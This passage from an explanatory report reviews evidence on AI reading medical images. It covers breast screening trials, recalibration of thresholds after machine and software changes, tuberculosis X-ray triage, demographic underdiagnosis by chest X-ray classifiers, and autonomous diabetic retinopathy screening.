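After adjustment, detection was 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). This is the more reliable of the two main findings, because the AI group was ahead even before adjustment and the known bias worked against it. The finding that AI didn't increase recalls depends entirely on the weighting. Correcting for easy scans should have raised the AI group's recall rate, yet the weighting lowered it from 44.5 to 37.4. Presumably the radiologists who used AI most tended to recall many women even without it.

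Eisemann and colleagues repeated the analysis with several other methods and got similar results. They also tested the model on a dummy intervention that should have had no effect and found almost none (0.8%). However, the main adjustment only separated scans rated normal from all others. Of those others, 3.7% in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group were suspicious enough to trigger the safety net. The AI group may therefore have had slightly more cancer to find, although differences between sites could also explain the gap.

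A bigger worry is that in situ cancers made up more than half of the increase in PRAIM, rising from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, a difference that could be due to chance, and the fastest-growing grade of invasive cancer fell from 0.8 to 0.6. In MASAI, by contrast, in situ disease accounted for less than a third of the extra cancers. PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers, so its gain in detection could include a good deal of overdiagnosis.

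A smaller German study shows how much the results depend on how the software is used. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) added Transpara, with the same algorithm as in MASAI, as a third reader alongside two radiologists. Every scan with a score of 10 went to the consensus conference. Among 15,356 women, the software raised the number of cancers found from 105 to 115 and recalls from 689 to 838. That is about 14 more false alarms for each extra cancer, whereas in MASAI false alarms barely rose. As a third reader, the software could only add cases for discussion, while in MASAI a low score could also lead a radiologist not to recall someone.

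In this study, all nine invasive cancers that only the software flagged were luminal A, the type with the best prognosis. The software missed 13 of the 115 cancers, including four that were triple-negative, an aggressive subtype. Those numbers are small, but they are a reason to keep human readers.

### Google's system on stored NHS mammograms

In the United Kingdom, the National Health Service (NHS) invites women for a mammogram every three years. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google system intended to replace the second of the two readers. Google employees were among the authors.

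Researchers ran version 1.2 of the system on mammograms from 115,973 women at five screening services, nearly all taken in 2015 and 2016, and followed the women's records for 39 months. By then 2,001 of the women had been diagnosed with cancer: 876 at the original screening, 336 between screenings (interval cancers) and 789 at the next screening. The system had a sensitivity of 0.541 and a specificity of 0.943, compared with 0.437 and 0.952 for the first human reader.

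Both sensitivities look poor because they include cancers that doctors found up to three years after the mammogram, many of which were invisible or didn't exist when it was taken. The system's sensitivity for cancers found at the original screening was 0.913.

The system flagged about 210 more women with cancer than the first reader did, and about 1,000 more without. Five false alarms per extra cancer may be acceptable, especially as a panel reviews disagreements before any woman is recalled. But the finding that specificity was non-inferior is weak evidence that the system kept false alarms low, because the allowed margin was five percentage points. The first reader wrongly flagged 4.8% of women without cancer, so a system that doubled the false alarms could still have passed.

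The system flagged a quarter of the interval cancers but marked the exact spot in only 58% of those, or perhaps 15% of all interval cancers. A flag in the wrong place might not lead a radiologist to the tumour.

Google's system did best with women attending for the first time. It flagged 7.1% of them, against 11.8% for the first reader, and found at least as many cancers. Radiologists normally compare a mammogram with earlier ones, which first-time attenders don't have. The system looked only at the current images, so the lack of earlier ones didn't affect it. Among women who had attended before, it flagged more people than the human readers did. *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists*, O'Hare's summary for Imperial College, credits the system with fewer false positives, but that holds only for first screens.

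Kelly and colleagues also simulated replacing the second reader with AI. Total reading time fell by 32% and detection rose by at least 17.7%. Arbitration, the review of doubtful cases by a third reader or a panel, rose by 60%, from 7,740 reads to 12,408. Some services let radiographers do ordinary reading but not arbitration, so the software would save some staff time but add work for the smaller group who can arbitrate. A linked study of 50,000 women also tried AI in arbitration, where it performed about as well as human arbitrators, according to MedImaging's *AI boosts breast cancer detection and cuts screening workload*.

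### Resetting the threshold in London

For the live test, Kelly and colleagues connected the system to two London screening services with a total of 12 sites from November 2023 to February 2024. It scored mammograms from 9,266 women, typically within 18 minutes, but no one used the results in the women's care.

The investigators had set each service's threshold using mammograms from around 2016. After about two weeks, they found that the system was flagging two to three times as many women as the first human reader. They raised both thresholds and kept counting:

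| | Flagged by AI | Flagged by first reader |
|---|---|---|
| Service 1, original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Service 1, new threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2, original threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Service 2, new threshold | 10.0% | 4.7% |

Their target was for the system to flag at most two percentage points more women than the first reader did. After the reset, Service 1 narrowly met this target, but at Service 2 the system still flagged over five points more women than the first reader did.

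The system still told cancer from healthy tissue as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98 for both the old and the new mammograms, but its scores had shifted, which AUROC doesn't measure. For example, if images from a service's new machines all score 0.05 higher, raising the threshold from 0.40 to 0.45 restores the old balance between missed cancers and false alarms. If only half the service's machines are new, no single threshold suits both the old and the new ones.

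New machines were probably part of the cause in London. In the stored mammograms, the system flagged 6.3% of women scanned on an older Hologic model and 10.9% of those scanned on a newer one, which had become more common by 2023. Human readers had also begun recalling fewer women, particularly at service 2, which widened the gap between them and the software. The mix of women differed too. Kelly and colleagues think that a new threshold can correct a moderate shift, but that a substantial change in how machines produce the images may require retraining the system.

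Because the investigators reset the threshold within weeks, they didn't yet know who had cancer and had to go by the share of women flagged. Raising the threshold always lowers that share, but it can also cause the system to miss cancers. The whole live test included only 73 cancers found at screening. If the system had caught 90% of them, the 95% confidence interval would have run from about 81% to 95%, too wide to show whether the reset had caused it to miss more cancers. A rise in flags can also mean that more of the women have cancer, in which case raising the threshold is the wrong response. Cancer was more common in the weeks after the reset than before it.

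Silent running exposed the problem before it could affect anyone. A hospital that had switched the system on with the 2016 settings would have sent far more cases to arbitration than planned.

### Results by demographic group

Kelly and colleagues compared the system with the first reader by age, ethnicity, neighbourhood deprivation and breast density, and found no consistent disadvantage for any group. They used the stored mammograms because two months of live data contained too few cancers.

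In two groups the system failed the test for non-inferior sensitivity, but neither result is good evidence of harm. Among women from the most deprived tenth of neighbourhoods, its sensitivity was 7 percentage points higher than the first reader's, but the confidence interval ran from 10 points lower to 24 points higher. Among women of mixed ethnicity, it was 4.8 points lower, a difference of one missed case among only 21 cancers.

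The system gave somewhat inflated scores to Asian women and to women in their fifties, mostly at thresholds above those in use. The inflation would matter if a service later raised its threshold, as both London services did.

The lack of clear differences is only partly reassuring. The investigators estimated that checking results for a group to within five percentage points takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers, or 10,000 to 15,000 mammograms. Only 1,132 women in the study were of mixed ethnicity, and many records did not include ethnicity. The investigators also excluded women who had neither a later negative screen nor a cancer diagnosis, which probably removed some of those who find it hardest to attend screening.

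### New software, same threshold

Software updates can shift scores just as new machines can. Vara updated its product ten times during PRAIM, including three changes to the underlying AI models, so the study's results average over several versions. The Norwegian study *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of an update more directly, because it compared Transpara 1.7 and 2.1 on the same 117,709 mammograms from 2009 to 2018.

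The new version gave a score of 10 to more of the cancers found at screening, but also to more mammograms overall, 12,605 instead of 11,963. A programme that sends every mammogram scored 10 to a second reader would have had 642 more to read. Among the 3,071 women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily, the share given a 10 rose from 25% to 31%. Those radiologists worked without AI, so it is uncertain whether the update would cause more false alarms in practice.

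Of the 200 interval cancers, 23 rose to a score of 10 and 24 fell below it, so the total with that score hardly changed. Eleven cancers that radiologists had found at screening also fell below 10, and both radiologists had rated three of these as at least moderately suspicious.

A Transpara score is a ranking by one version of the software, not a fixed probability of cancer. A programme that assigns two readers to every mammogram scoring 10 can therefore send different women to the second reader after an update. Radiologists would also have to relearn how far to trust a score of 10. Comparing the old and new versions on the programme's own recent mammograms before switching would reveal much of this change, whatever the legal rules on updates require. Larsen and colleagues used images from a single make of machine, so the size of the change could differ on other makes.

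### EDITH: 660,000 women and several products

The UK's EDITH trial (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) should answer several of these questions. It began in Cambridgeshire in November 2026, and The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that recruitment is under way. The investigators plan to include about 660,000 women at around 30 screening centres.

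ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial's public registration, sets out the design. The investigators randomise whole clinic days, so that everyone screened at a centre on a given day has the same type of reading. There are three:

- **Standard reading:** two human experts read each mammogram.
- **AI as second reader:** one expert reads the mammogram, and the AI then looks for cancers the expert may have missed.
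- **AI as triage:** the AI scores the mammogram before anyone reads it. One expert reads those with low scores and two read those with high scores, and the experts know the AI's result. Mammograms with very high scores always go to arbitration.

In every group, at least one expert looks at each mammogram, and at least two make the final decision on cancer. Women can opt out. If the software can't process a mammogram, for example because of breast implants, two experts read it as usual. The woman still counts in her assigned group, which makes the results closer to those of a real programme.

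Each centre starts with a short set-up period in which two experts read as usual with the AI's results also available, according to the University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026). This gives staff time to learn the system and check that it works as expected. A similar period would have revealed the excess flags in London.

The trial's main outcomes are cancer detection and recalls. The investigators consider it worthwhile to detect one extra cancer per 1,000 women, the gain in MASAI's interim analysis, and will accept up to two extra recalls per 1,000. Their limit on recalls is far stricter than the five-percentage-point margin in the Google study, which equals 50 per 1,000. But the main analysis comes before the interval cancers are known, so a good result when the trial ends, due in 2029, could still include overdiagnosis.

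Results on interval cancers will follow after about three more years. At the rate Kelly and colleagues recorded, each group of 220,000 women would have roughly 640 interval cancers, compared with 93 in MASAI's standard group. If AI cuts interval cancers by 12%, as MASAI's best estimate suggests, EDITH would have about a 60% chance of confirming the reduction with either type of AI-supported reading.

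EDITH also compares AI products. Prevent Breast Cancer's *AI breast screening trial* cites a BBC report that the trial will use five. Each centre uses one randomly assigned product throughout. With about six centres per product, it would be hard to tell whether differences in results came from the product or the centre. Towards the end of the trial, the investigators therefore plan to run the competing systems on stored EDITH mammograms and compare their accuracy by vendor, make of mammography machine, age, ethnicity, breast density and socioeconomic status. This will compare the software fairly, but it won't show how well radiologists work with each product.

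Another aim is to develop a method of post-market surveillance for a national rollout. The registration doesn't describe the method, but the London test suggests that individual centres couldn't carry out this surveillance alone. Two services together had 73 cancers in about two months, and checking one ethnic group properly takes at least 150 cancers. About 2.1 million women a year attend screening in the UK, according to 张 (2026), in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, so pooled national data could include that many for all but the smallest groups if clinics record ethnicity reliably.

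The Royal College of Radiologists, the profession's UK body, supports the trial but has reservations. In *RCR response to the DHSC’s announcement of funding for EDITH*, its president, Katharine Halliday, warned that AI "carries major risks" and called expert clinical oversight essential. When recruitment began, the College added in *Real potential but not a quick fix* that the trial won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists. Recruitment is due to run until late 2028 and every mammogram will still need at least one human reader, which supports the College's point.

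## Chest X-rays: tuberculosis screening and missed disease in some patient groups

In tuberculosis screening, software already reads X-rays without a radiologist, which none of the breast trials allowed. Tuberculosis is a bacterial infection, usually of the lungs, that killed more than 1.23 million people in 2024, according to Carnimeo, in *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding*. Antibiotics can cure it, but Scott, Perumal and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection*, cite estimates that 2.7 million of the 10.8 million people who fell ill in 2023 went undiagnosed or unreported. Many patients have no cough or fever, so asking about symptoms doesn't find them. A chest X-ray often does, but many places with a lot of tuberculosis have few radiologists.

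### From X-ray to laboratory test

A screening team takes a digital X-ray, often with a portable machine in a tent or on a truck. The software scores the image from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, and anyone who scores above the threshold gives a sample of sputum (mucus coughed up from the lungs). The usual laboratory test is Xpert MTB/RIF Ultra (Xpert), which detects the bacterium's DNA. PATH's *Diagnosing TB earlier with AI-enabled X-rays* reports that health workers using such a system at a hospital in western Kenya identify possible cases "within minutes". The laboratory result takes longer, so the software speeds up the choice of whom to test more than it speeds up diagnosis.

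A laboratory has to confirm each case, so most false alarms lead to a sputum test rather than months of antibiotics. Missed cases are more serious, because someone with tuberculosis who has a low score and no symptoms goes home without a test and may infect other people.

In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended that screening programmes may use such software in place of human readers for people aged 15 and over. The recommendation was conditional and rested on evidence that WHO rated as low-certainty. This evidence came from three evaluations whose methods differed too much to pool the results, according to WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale*. WHO (2025) kept the recommendation in a later guideline. In June 2025 it also announced that six products had met its standards after independent testing, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided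 detection of TB on* (2025). The recommendation still excludes children. Tuberculosis often looks different in a child's chest, with swollen lymph nodes instead of the cavities common in adults. In *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues (2026) warn that software trained on adults could miss it.

### Field results from Delhi, Manila and southern Africa

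A programme in Delhi's slums X-rayed 168,568 people in nine months, and its AI software flagged 18,377 of them. Laboratories confirmed tuberculosis in 877, about one in 192 people screened, according to The Pioneer's *AI chest x-ray screening flags 18,000, confirms 877 TB cases in slum* (2026). A project in Tondo, a very crowded district of Manila, found 633 cases among 14,739 people, about one in 23. Differences in how common tuberculosis is and who comes for screening probably explain the gap more than the software does.

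Neither programme had a comparison group, so nobody knows how many of these patients a clinic would have found anyway. Nguyen and colleagues describe the evidence on survival and lasting cure as limited. The closest evidence comes from a trial in Lesotho and South Africa. IDSA Reporter's *Adding CRP to CAD-guided TB screening offers no benefit* (2026) reports that 70 of the 78 people diagnosed at enrolment were on treatment by day 56. Of the 100 people with tuberculosis confirmed by that date, 46 had none of the four main symptoms.

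The same trial tested a cheaper-looking pathway. Reither, Vanobberghen and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based tuberculosis screening with computer-aided detection technology alone and in combination with*, screened 20,023 adults and gave those with middling scores a blood test for inflammation, so that fewer would need Xpert. It didn't work. Of 73 cases that at least one pathway found, the software alone led to 69 and the combination to 60, and the combination cost 37% more per case. (The 69 out of 73 isn't a sensitivity, because it leaves out everyone whom both pathways missed.)

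Estimates of accuracy vary a lot. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) reports on 52,835 people screened in Uganda with a product called qXR. At the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5, the estimated sensitivity was 79.1% and the estimated specificity was 94.8%. But the 83% of participants who scored below 0.1 did not give sputum, so the estimate assumes that 0.1% of them had tuberculosis. If the true share was 0.3%, sensitivity would be 65.6%.

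Scott and colleagues got worse results in South Africa with another product, CAD4TB. At the manufacturer's threshold of 50 out of 100, sensitivity was 62.1%. Lowering the threshold to 5 raised sensitivity to 90.4% but left specificity at only 44.9%. WHO used to ask for at least 70% specificity at 90% sensitivity and cut this to 60% in 2025, so the software missed both targets. The results differ from Uganda's partly because the South African comparison group was drawn from people with symptoms, risk factors or an abnormal X-ray, which excluded most of the healthy people the software can easily rule out. Expert human readers did no better on the same images. At about 85% sensitivity, their specificity was 49.8%, compared with 54.1% for the software.

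Scott and colleagues also modelled the whole pathway for 10,000 people, 100 of them with tuberculosis:

| Who gets an Xpert test | Tests | Cases found | Healthy people wrongly diagnosed | Cost per case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 65 | 198 | $4,698 |
| Scores above 5 | 5,545 | 59 | 109 | $3,745 |
| Scores above 24 | 2,987 | 50 | 58 | $2,940 |
| Scores above 50 | 1,082 | 40 | 20 | $2,207 |

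Even testing everyone with Xpert finds only 65 of the 100 cases, because the test misses some. It also wrongly diagnoses three healthy people for every real patient, so using the software to choose whom to test spares many people needless treatment. Average costs understate the cost of finding each extra case at low thresholds. Lowering the threshold from 24 to 5 finds nine more cases for about $74,000, or roughly $8,300 each.

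### Why programmes must set their own thresholds

The same tuberculosis score can mean different things in different places, and it is not a probability. Scars from healed tuberculosis raise the scores of people who are now well. HIV and old age can make active disease look less typical, which lowers the scores of people who are ill. The X-ray machine also affects scores. Reither and colleagues had to reset their thresholds early in the trial because scores depended heavily on the equipment, and Lesotho used a portable system while South Africa used a stationary one. Newer mammography machines probably caused the same problem in London.

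In a hypothetical example, two towns each screen 10,000 people with the same software and threshold. Town A has little tuberculosis and a young population. Town B is an old mining town where many people have HIV or scarred lungs.

| Illustrative figures | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| People with tuberculosis | 50 | 200 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 80% |
| Specificity | 95% | 80% |
| Sick people flagged | 45 | 160 |
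| Healthy people flagged | 498 | 1,960 |
| Laboratory tests needed | 543 | 2,120 |
| Cases missed | 5 | 40 |

Town B needs four times as many tests and still misses eight times as many people. If each town's laboratory can do 1,000 tests, Town A should lower its threshold and use the spare capacity. Town B has to raise its threshold or buy more machines. If raising it changes sensitivity to 65% and specificity to 92%, the laboratory can manage the resulting 914 samples, but the programme misses 70 people.

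The Manila project faced this choice. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff ran the software on 641 earlier X-rays to find the threshold score that would refer the same share of people as the radiologists had, about 35%. This was also the most the laboratory could handle, at 30 samples a day from up to 87 people screened. Staff started with a threshold of 25, but referrals exceeded the limit within two weeks, so they raised it to 28. Eight months later, they checked how many cases had scored just above 28 and raised the threshold to 32, which would have avoided 402 tests and missed seven of 340 known cases.

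The manufacturer's recommended threshold of 60 would have missed 88 of the 340 cases, or 26%. All of these counts understate the misses, since the 340 cases include only people who scored at least 28. WHO's toolkit *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted* provides a more rigorous method that calculates the missed cases, unnecessary tests and costs at each threshold, but it requires a research study that many programmes can't afford. The Manila method is cruder and gives priority to limiting the laboratory's workload, but for a programme with no research staff, it is still far better than using the manufacturer's threshold.

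### Classifiers that called sick patients healthy

A threshold that works well for a town on average can still work poorly for some groups within it. In South Africa, the AUROC was 0.76 for people with HIV and 0.85 for people without, with similar drops for people over 55 and people who had previously had tuberculosis. Scott and colleagues note that older people and people with HIV are also more likely to die of the disease.

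In 2021 Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues published *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, a study of more general chest X-ray software. They trained classifiers, programs that sort images into categories, on large American collections of X-rays and measured how often the programs gave the label "no finding" to patients who had disease. This underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20 and those on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The rate was often higher still for people in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. No hospital was using these research models, but a hospital that let such a model clear X-rays as normal by itself would send patients in these groups home undiagnosed more often than other patients.

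A year later, Judy Gichoya and colleagues showed that models can tell a patient's self-reported race from an X-ray, with AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.99. Radiologists can't do this, and the researchers couldn't find a simple explanation. Body mass index was a poor predictor of race, and models still identified race in images degraded until they were hard to recognise as X-rays.

Newer systems have the same problem. Vision-language models learn from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, without separate disease labels. In 2025 Yuzhe Yang and colleagues tested leading models on five datasets from several countries. The models missed disease in women and Black patients more often than board-certified radiologists did, and even more often in Black women.

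### Shortcuts, labels and disease rates

Many researchers suspect that models miss disease in some groups because they use demographic traits as shortcuts. If 30% of the training X-rays from one group show disease and only 15% from another, a model that can tell the groups apart may give the second group lower scores, even when the lungs look the same. *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) extends the idea to signs of how staff took the image, such as the use of a portable bedside machine, which suggests a very sick patient. William Lotter reported in 2024 that such technical factors help models recognise race, and that adjusting for them reduced underdiagnosis. That result suggests that models use shortcuts, though the cue may be the machine rather than the patient's body.

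Gichoya's finding doesn't prove that models use racial shortcuts, though it is often taken as proof. Ben Glocker and colleagues concluded in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest x-ray disease detection models* that recovering race from a model's internal data doesn't establish that the model relies on it to diagnose disease. A better test is to remove the information and measure the gap between groups again, as *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) does. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) describes a program that edits the X-rays themselves to hide demographic attributes. The difference in AUROC between the sexes fell from 0.031 to 0.026, and the difference between age groups didn't change. This is weak evidence against shortcuts as the main cause, since the editing may have left some cues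 in place.

Biased labels could also produce the gap, or hide it. Most large X-ray collections get their labels from software that reads old radiology reports. If radiologists used to overlook disease in one group, the model learns to overlook it too, and the test set contains the same errors. Mélanie Bernhardt, Charles Jones and Glocker raised this objection to the 2021 study, arguing that its random split into training and test data made the gaps very hard to interpret. Tuberculosis studies avoid the problem by using a sputum test as the reference, which doesn't depend on radiology reports. The software still did worse in people with HIV, so biased reports can't explain that gap.

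Real differences between groups in how common and how severe disease is could also explain the gap. A lower disease rate doesn't by itself change the share of sick patients who fall below a fixed threshold, but groups with less disease may also be younger or have milder illness, which is harder to see. Glocker and colleagues proposed checking this by resampling the test set until the groups match in age and disease. If the gap disappears, the mix of patients was responsible. The comparison with radiologists in Yang's 2025 study counts somewhat against this explanation, because radiologists should also have had trouble with images that were harder to read.

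If AUROC is equal in two groups but the model misses more disease in one, the cause is applying the same threshold to both. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared* (2026) attributes the gaps by race and sex to this. The HIV gap in South Africa has a different cause, because the software there is worse at telling sick people from healthy ones, and changing the threshold cannot fix that.

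Separate thresholds for each group sound like an easy remedy for the first kind of gap, but the data from Uganda show a conflict. Tuberculosis was four times as common among the men as among the women. Sung and colleagues therefore calculated thresholds at which a person's chance of a positive Xpert result was about 2% in either sex, and got 0.52 for men and 0.81 for women. From their counts, raising the women's threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 would have saved 500 tests and missed seven cases. The same number of tests, given to men who scored between 0.3 and 0.5, would have found about 14. So a programme that wants the most cases per test should move tests from women to men. But the share of known female cases below the threshold would then rise from 17% to 25%, compared with 13% for men. (Nobody tested people who scored below 0.1, so the real shares are higher.)

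Whether that is fair depends on whether a programme should give people at equal risk the same chance of a test, or people who are ill the same chance of detection. In Uganda, setting thresholds by both age and sex raised overall sensitivity only slightly, from 75.0% to 76.9%, at the same specificity.

### Corrections that fail at the next hospital

Developers can train a model to ignore demographic information or to perform equally well in each group. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yang and colleagues trained thousands of models using various such methods. Many of the corrections worked on new patients from the hospital that had supplied the training data, closing most of the gap between groups with little loss of accuracy. But the models that were fairest at that hospital were often no longer the fairest on data from other hospitals. A correction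 cancels the link between group and disease in one hospital's records, and another hospital's records may have a different link or none.

In the same study, the models that held up best elsewhere tended to be those whose internal data contained the least demographic information. This is a correlation across models, so it can help a buyer choose between them but doesn't guarantee that a particular model will hold up. *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* also warns against removing too much of this information, because forcing all groups to look alike inside a model can suppress differences that matter for diagnosis.

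Some later results are more encouraging. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) describes a method that needs less computation because it replaces only the final layer of a trained model, the part that turns image features into a diagnosis. Combined with extra training on carefully chosen examples, the method reduced bias by sex, age and race, both on familiar data and on data from another source. The test used two American collections, so it gives little evidence of how well the method would work in Kampala or Manila.

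A hospital therefore has to measure missed disease by group on its own patients, at the threshold it uses. Researchers have also compared groups for retinal software and the Epic sepsis model. For rare conditions, the number of cases in each group quickly becomes too small for a reliable comparison. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026) recommends publishing the number of cases behind each group's result and the uncertainty of that result. It presents its own method as a way to measure unfairness, not yet as a remedy. Tuberculosis programmes often lack even the basic records. The Manila team had no reliable data on HIV, and in Uganda the HIV status of 45% of participants was unknown, although HIV is one of the conditions most likely to make the software miss a case.

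## Diabetic eye disease: screening results without a specialist

In tuberculosis screening, software selects who gets a laboratory test, but some retinal software produces the result that the clinic gives the patient, without an eye specialist looking at the photograph. This software checks for diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The disease is a leading cause of blindness among working-age adults, and treatment works best early. Everyone with diabetes should therefore have regular eye examinations, but fewer than half of American patients keep to the recommended schedule, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018).

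### From photograph to result

The American company IDx designed its system, IDx-DR, for primary care clinics. A staff member takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and one on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. In the trial by Abràmoff and colleagues, the operators had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training.

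The software first checks that the photographs are sharp and well exposed and show the right area. If they don't pass after three attempts, the operator widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and gets three more attempts. If those also fail, the software reports that the image quality is insufficient.

When the photographs pass, separate detectors look for signs of disease, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. Another algorithm combines their findings and reports whether "more than mild" retinopathy was detected, using a threshold that IDx fixed in advance. A "detected" result also covers macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. The process takes seconds. The current version, LumineticsCore, sends its result straight to the patient's electronic record, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*.

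In the breast trials a radiologist could overrule the software, but a clinic using IDx-DR usually has nobody who can, because few family doctors feel able to judge a retinal photograph. Although the software is called "autonomous", *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* explains that it picks out patients who need a specialist and doesn't make the final diagnosis. A false alarm therefore leads to an unnecessary appointment, not unnecessary treatment. A patient whom the software wrongly clears gets no second opinion and may not be screened again for a year.

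### The IDx-DR trial of 2017

Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten American primary care sites between January and July 2017. After IDx-DR gave its result, certified photographers took wider, three-dimensional photographs of the same eyes and scanned their retinal thickness. Expert readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the images without seeing the software's output.

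Of the 819 patients with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy on the photographs, and the software flagged 173 of them. The reported sensitivity was 87.2% and the specificity 90.7%. The software flagged all 16 patients with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form, in which fragile new blood vessels grow on the retina. In an earlier laboratory test, an almost identical system had reached 97% sensitivity. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to novice photographers and partly to a stricter comparison, since the Wisconsin readers used photographs that covered more than twice as much of each retina as the software's did.

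The paper describes the system as exceeding a sensitivity target of 85%. The best estimate was above 85%, but its 95% confidence interval extends down to 81.8%. The formal statistical test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75%.

To find enough cases, the investigators recruited extra patients with high blood sugar. Among the 500 patients not recruited this way, 19% (97) had the disease. In 1,000 patients like these, IDx-DR would correctly refer about 169, wrongly refer 75 and miss 25. The PPV would be 69%, far higher than in breast screening, because retinopathy is common in people with diabetes.

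The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR in April 2018 for people aged 22 and over with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. It was the first system in any field of medicine that the agency allowed to give a diagnostic result without a clinician interpreting the image. IDx paid for the trial, and Abràmoff worked for the company, but an outside contractor held the software and the results so that IDx couldn't alter either.

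Two other autonomous systems, EyeArt and AEYE-DS, also have FDA clearance. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the manufacturer of AEYE-DS, report three studies of the system in over 1,200 patients. The maker of IDx-DR has also tested a version for a cheaper handheld camera, described in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*. This version needs only one photograph per eye, which is easier for staff but captures less of the retina.

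### Patients the software could not grade

IDx-DR failed to give a result for 33 of the 852 patients whom the Wisconsin centre had graded, or 3.9%, even after up to six attempts. Ten of the 33 had more than mild retinopathy. The published sensitivity and specificity leave all 33 out, but a clinic has to do something with them:

| What happens to the 33 ungradable patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
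|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | 87.4% (173 of 198) | 89.5% (556 of 621) |
| All see an eye doctor | 88.0% (183 of 208) | 86.3% (556 of 644) |
| None sees an eye doctor | 83.2% (173 of 208) | 89.9% (579 of 644) |

(The first row differs slightly from the published figures, which come from a statistical model that also corrects for the extra high-risk patients.)

The middle row describes a clinic that refers everyone without a result and whose patients all attend. Real clinics will fall between the middle and bottom rows. The differences are small here because few patients were ungradable. In *Real-world artificial intelligence-based opportunistic screening for diabetic retinopathy*, a study of five Australian clinics, 14% of patients were ungradable, mostly because of small pupils or cataracts. The reported sensitivity of 96.9% excludes those patients. If they had the disease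 as often as everyone else and nobody followed them up, the clinics would have found about 83% of cases.

Leaving patients out can also hide differences between groups. In the IDx-DR trial, Black patients made up 28% of the 819 people analysed but 47% of the 73 left out. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, yet a gap that large would arise by chance in only about one in a thousand trials. Of the 73, 40 lacked a complete grading from Wisconsin, so the software wasn't responsible for all the exclusions.

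### Google's system in Thai clinics

Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retina specialists when Google began testing its screening system there in 2018. Nurses photographed patients' eyes at check-ups and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, and the results could take ten weeks. Google's software could in principle produce a result in under ten minutes.

Google researchers visited 11 clinics over eight months to observe and interview nurses. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, report that the model required better images than the clinics could reliably take. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images. Those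 patients had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse could see no sign of disease. The software ran on remote servers, so slow internet connections delayed screening. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

Even an accurate system can miss many cases if patients don't travel for follow-up. If software with 91% sensitivity can't grade a fifth of patients, and none of them travels to the second clinic, the programme finds about 73% of cases. Google changed the procedure during the study. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that specialists began reviewing the ungradable images together with the patient's records, and patients travelled only if the specialist thought it necessary. This spared some patients the trip, but it required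 specialists again, which the software was supposed to avoid.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports the accuracy study that took place alongside this fieldwork. It analysed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. For retinopathy that threatened sight, the software had a sensitivity of 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the regional specialists who checked each image. Specificity was about 95% for both. So the software was at least as good as the specialists at reading the photographs, and the problems in the clinics came from the rest of the screening process. Clinics still referred 31.5% of the patients, since ungradable images and poor eyesight were also reasons for referral. Because specialists checked every image, the study doesn't show what would have happened without them.

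Google has since licensed the model to companies in India and Thailand and reports more than 600,000 screenings worldwide. Its Thai partner, Perceptra, plans about a million free screenings over ten years, according to หวาง (2025) in *Google ร่วมมือ Perceptra ให้บริการตรวจคัดกรองภาวะเบาหวานขึ้นจอประสาทตาด้วย AI แก่ผู้ด้อยโอกาส 1 ล้านคน*.

### Eight systems on the same London patients

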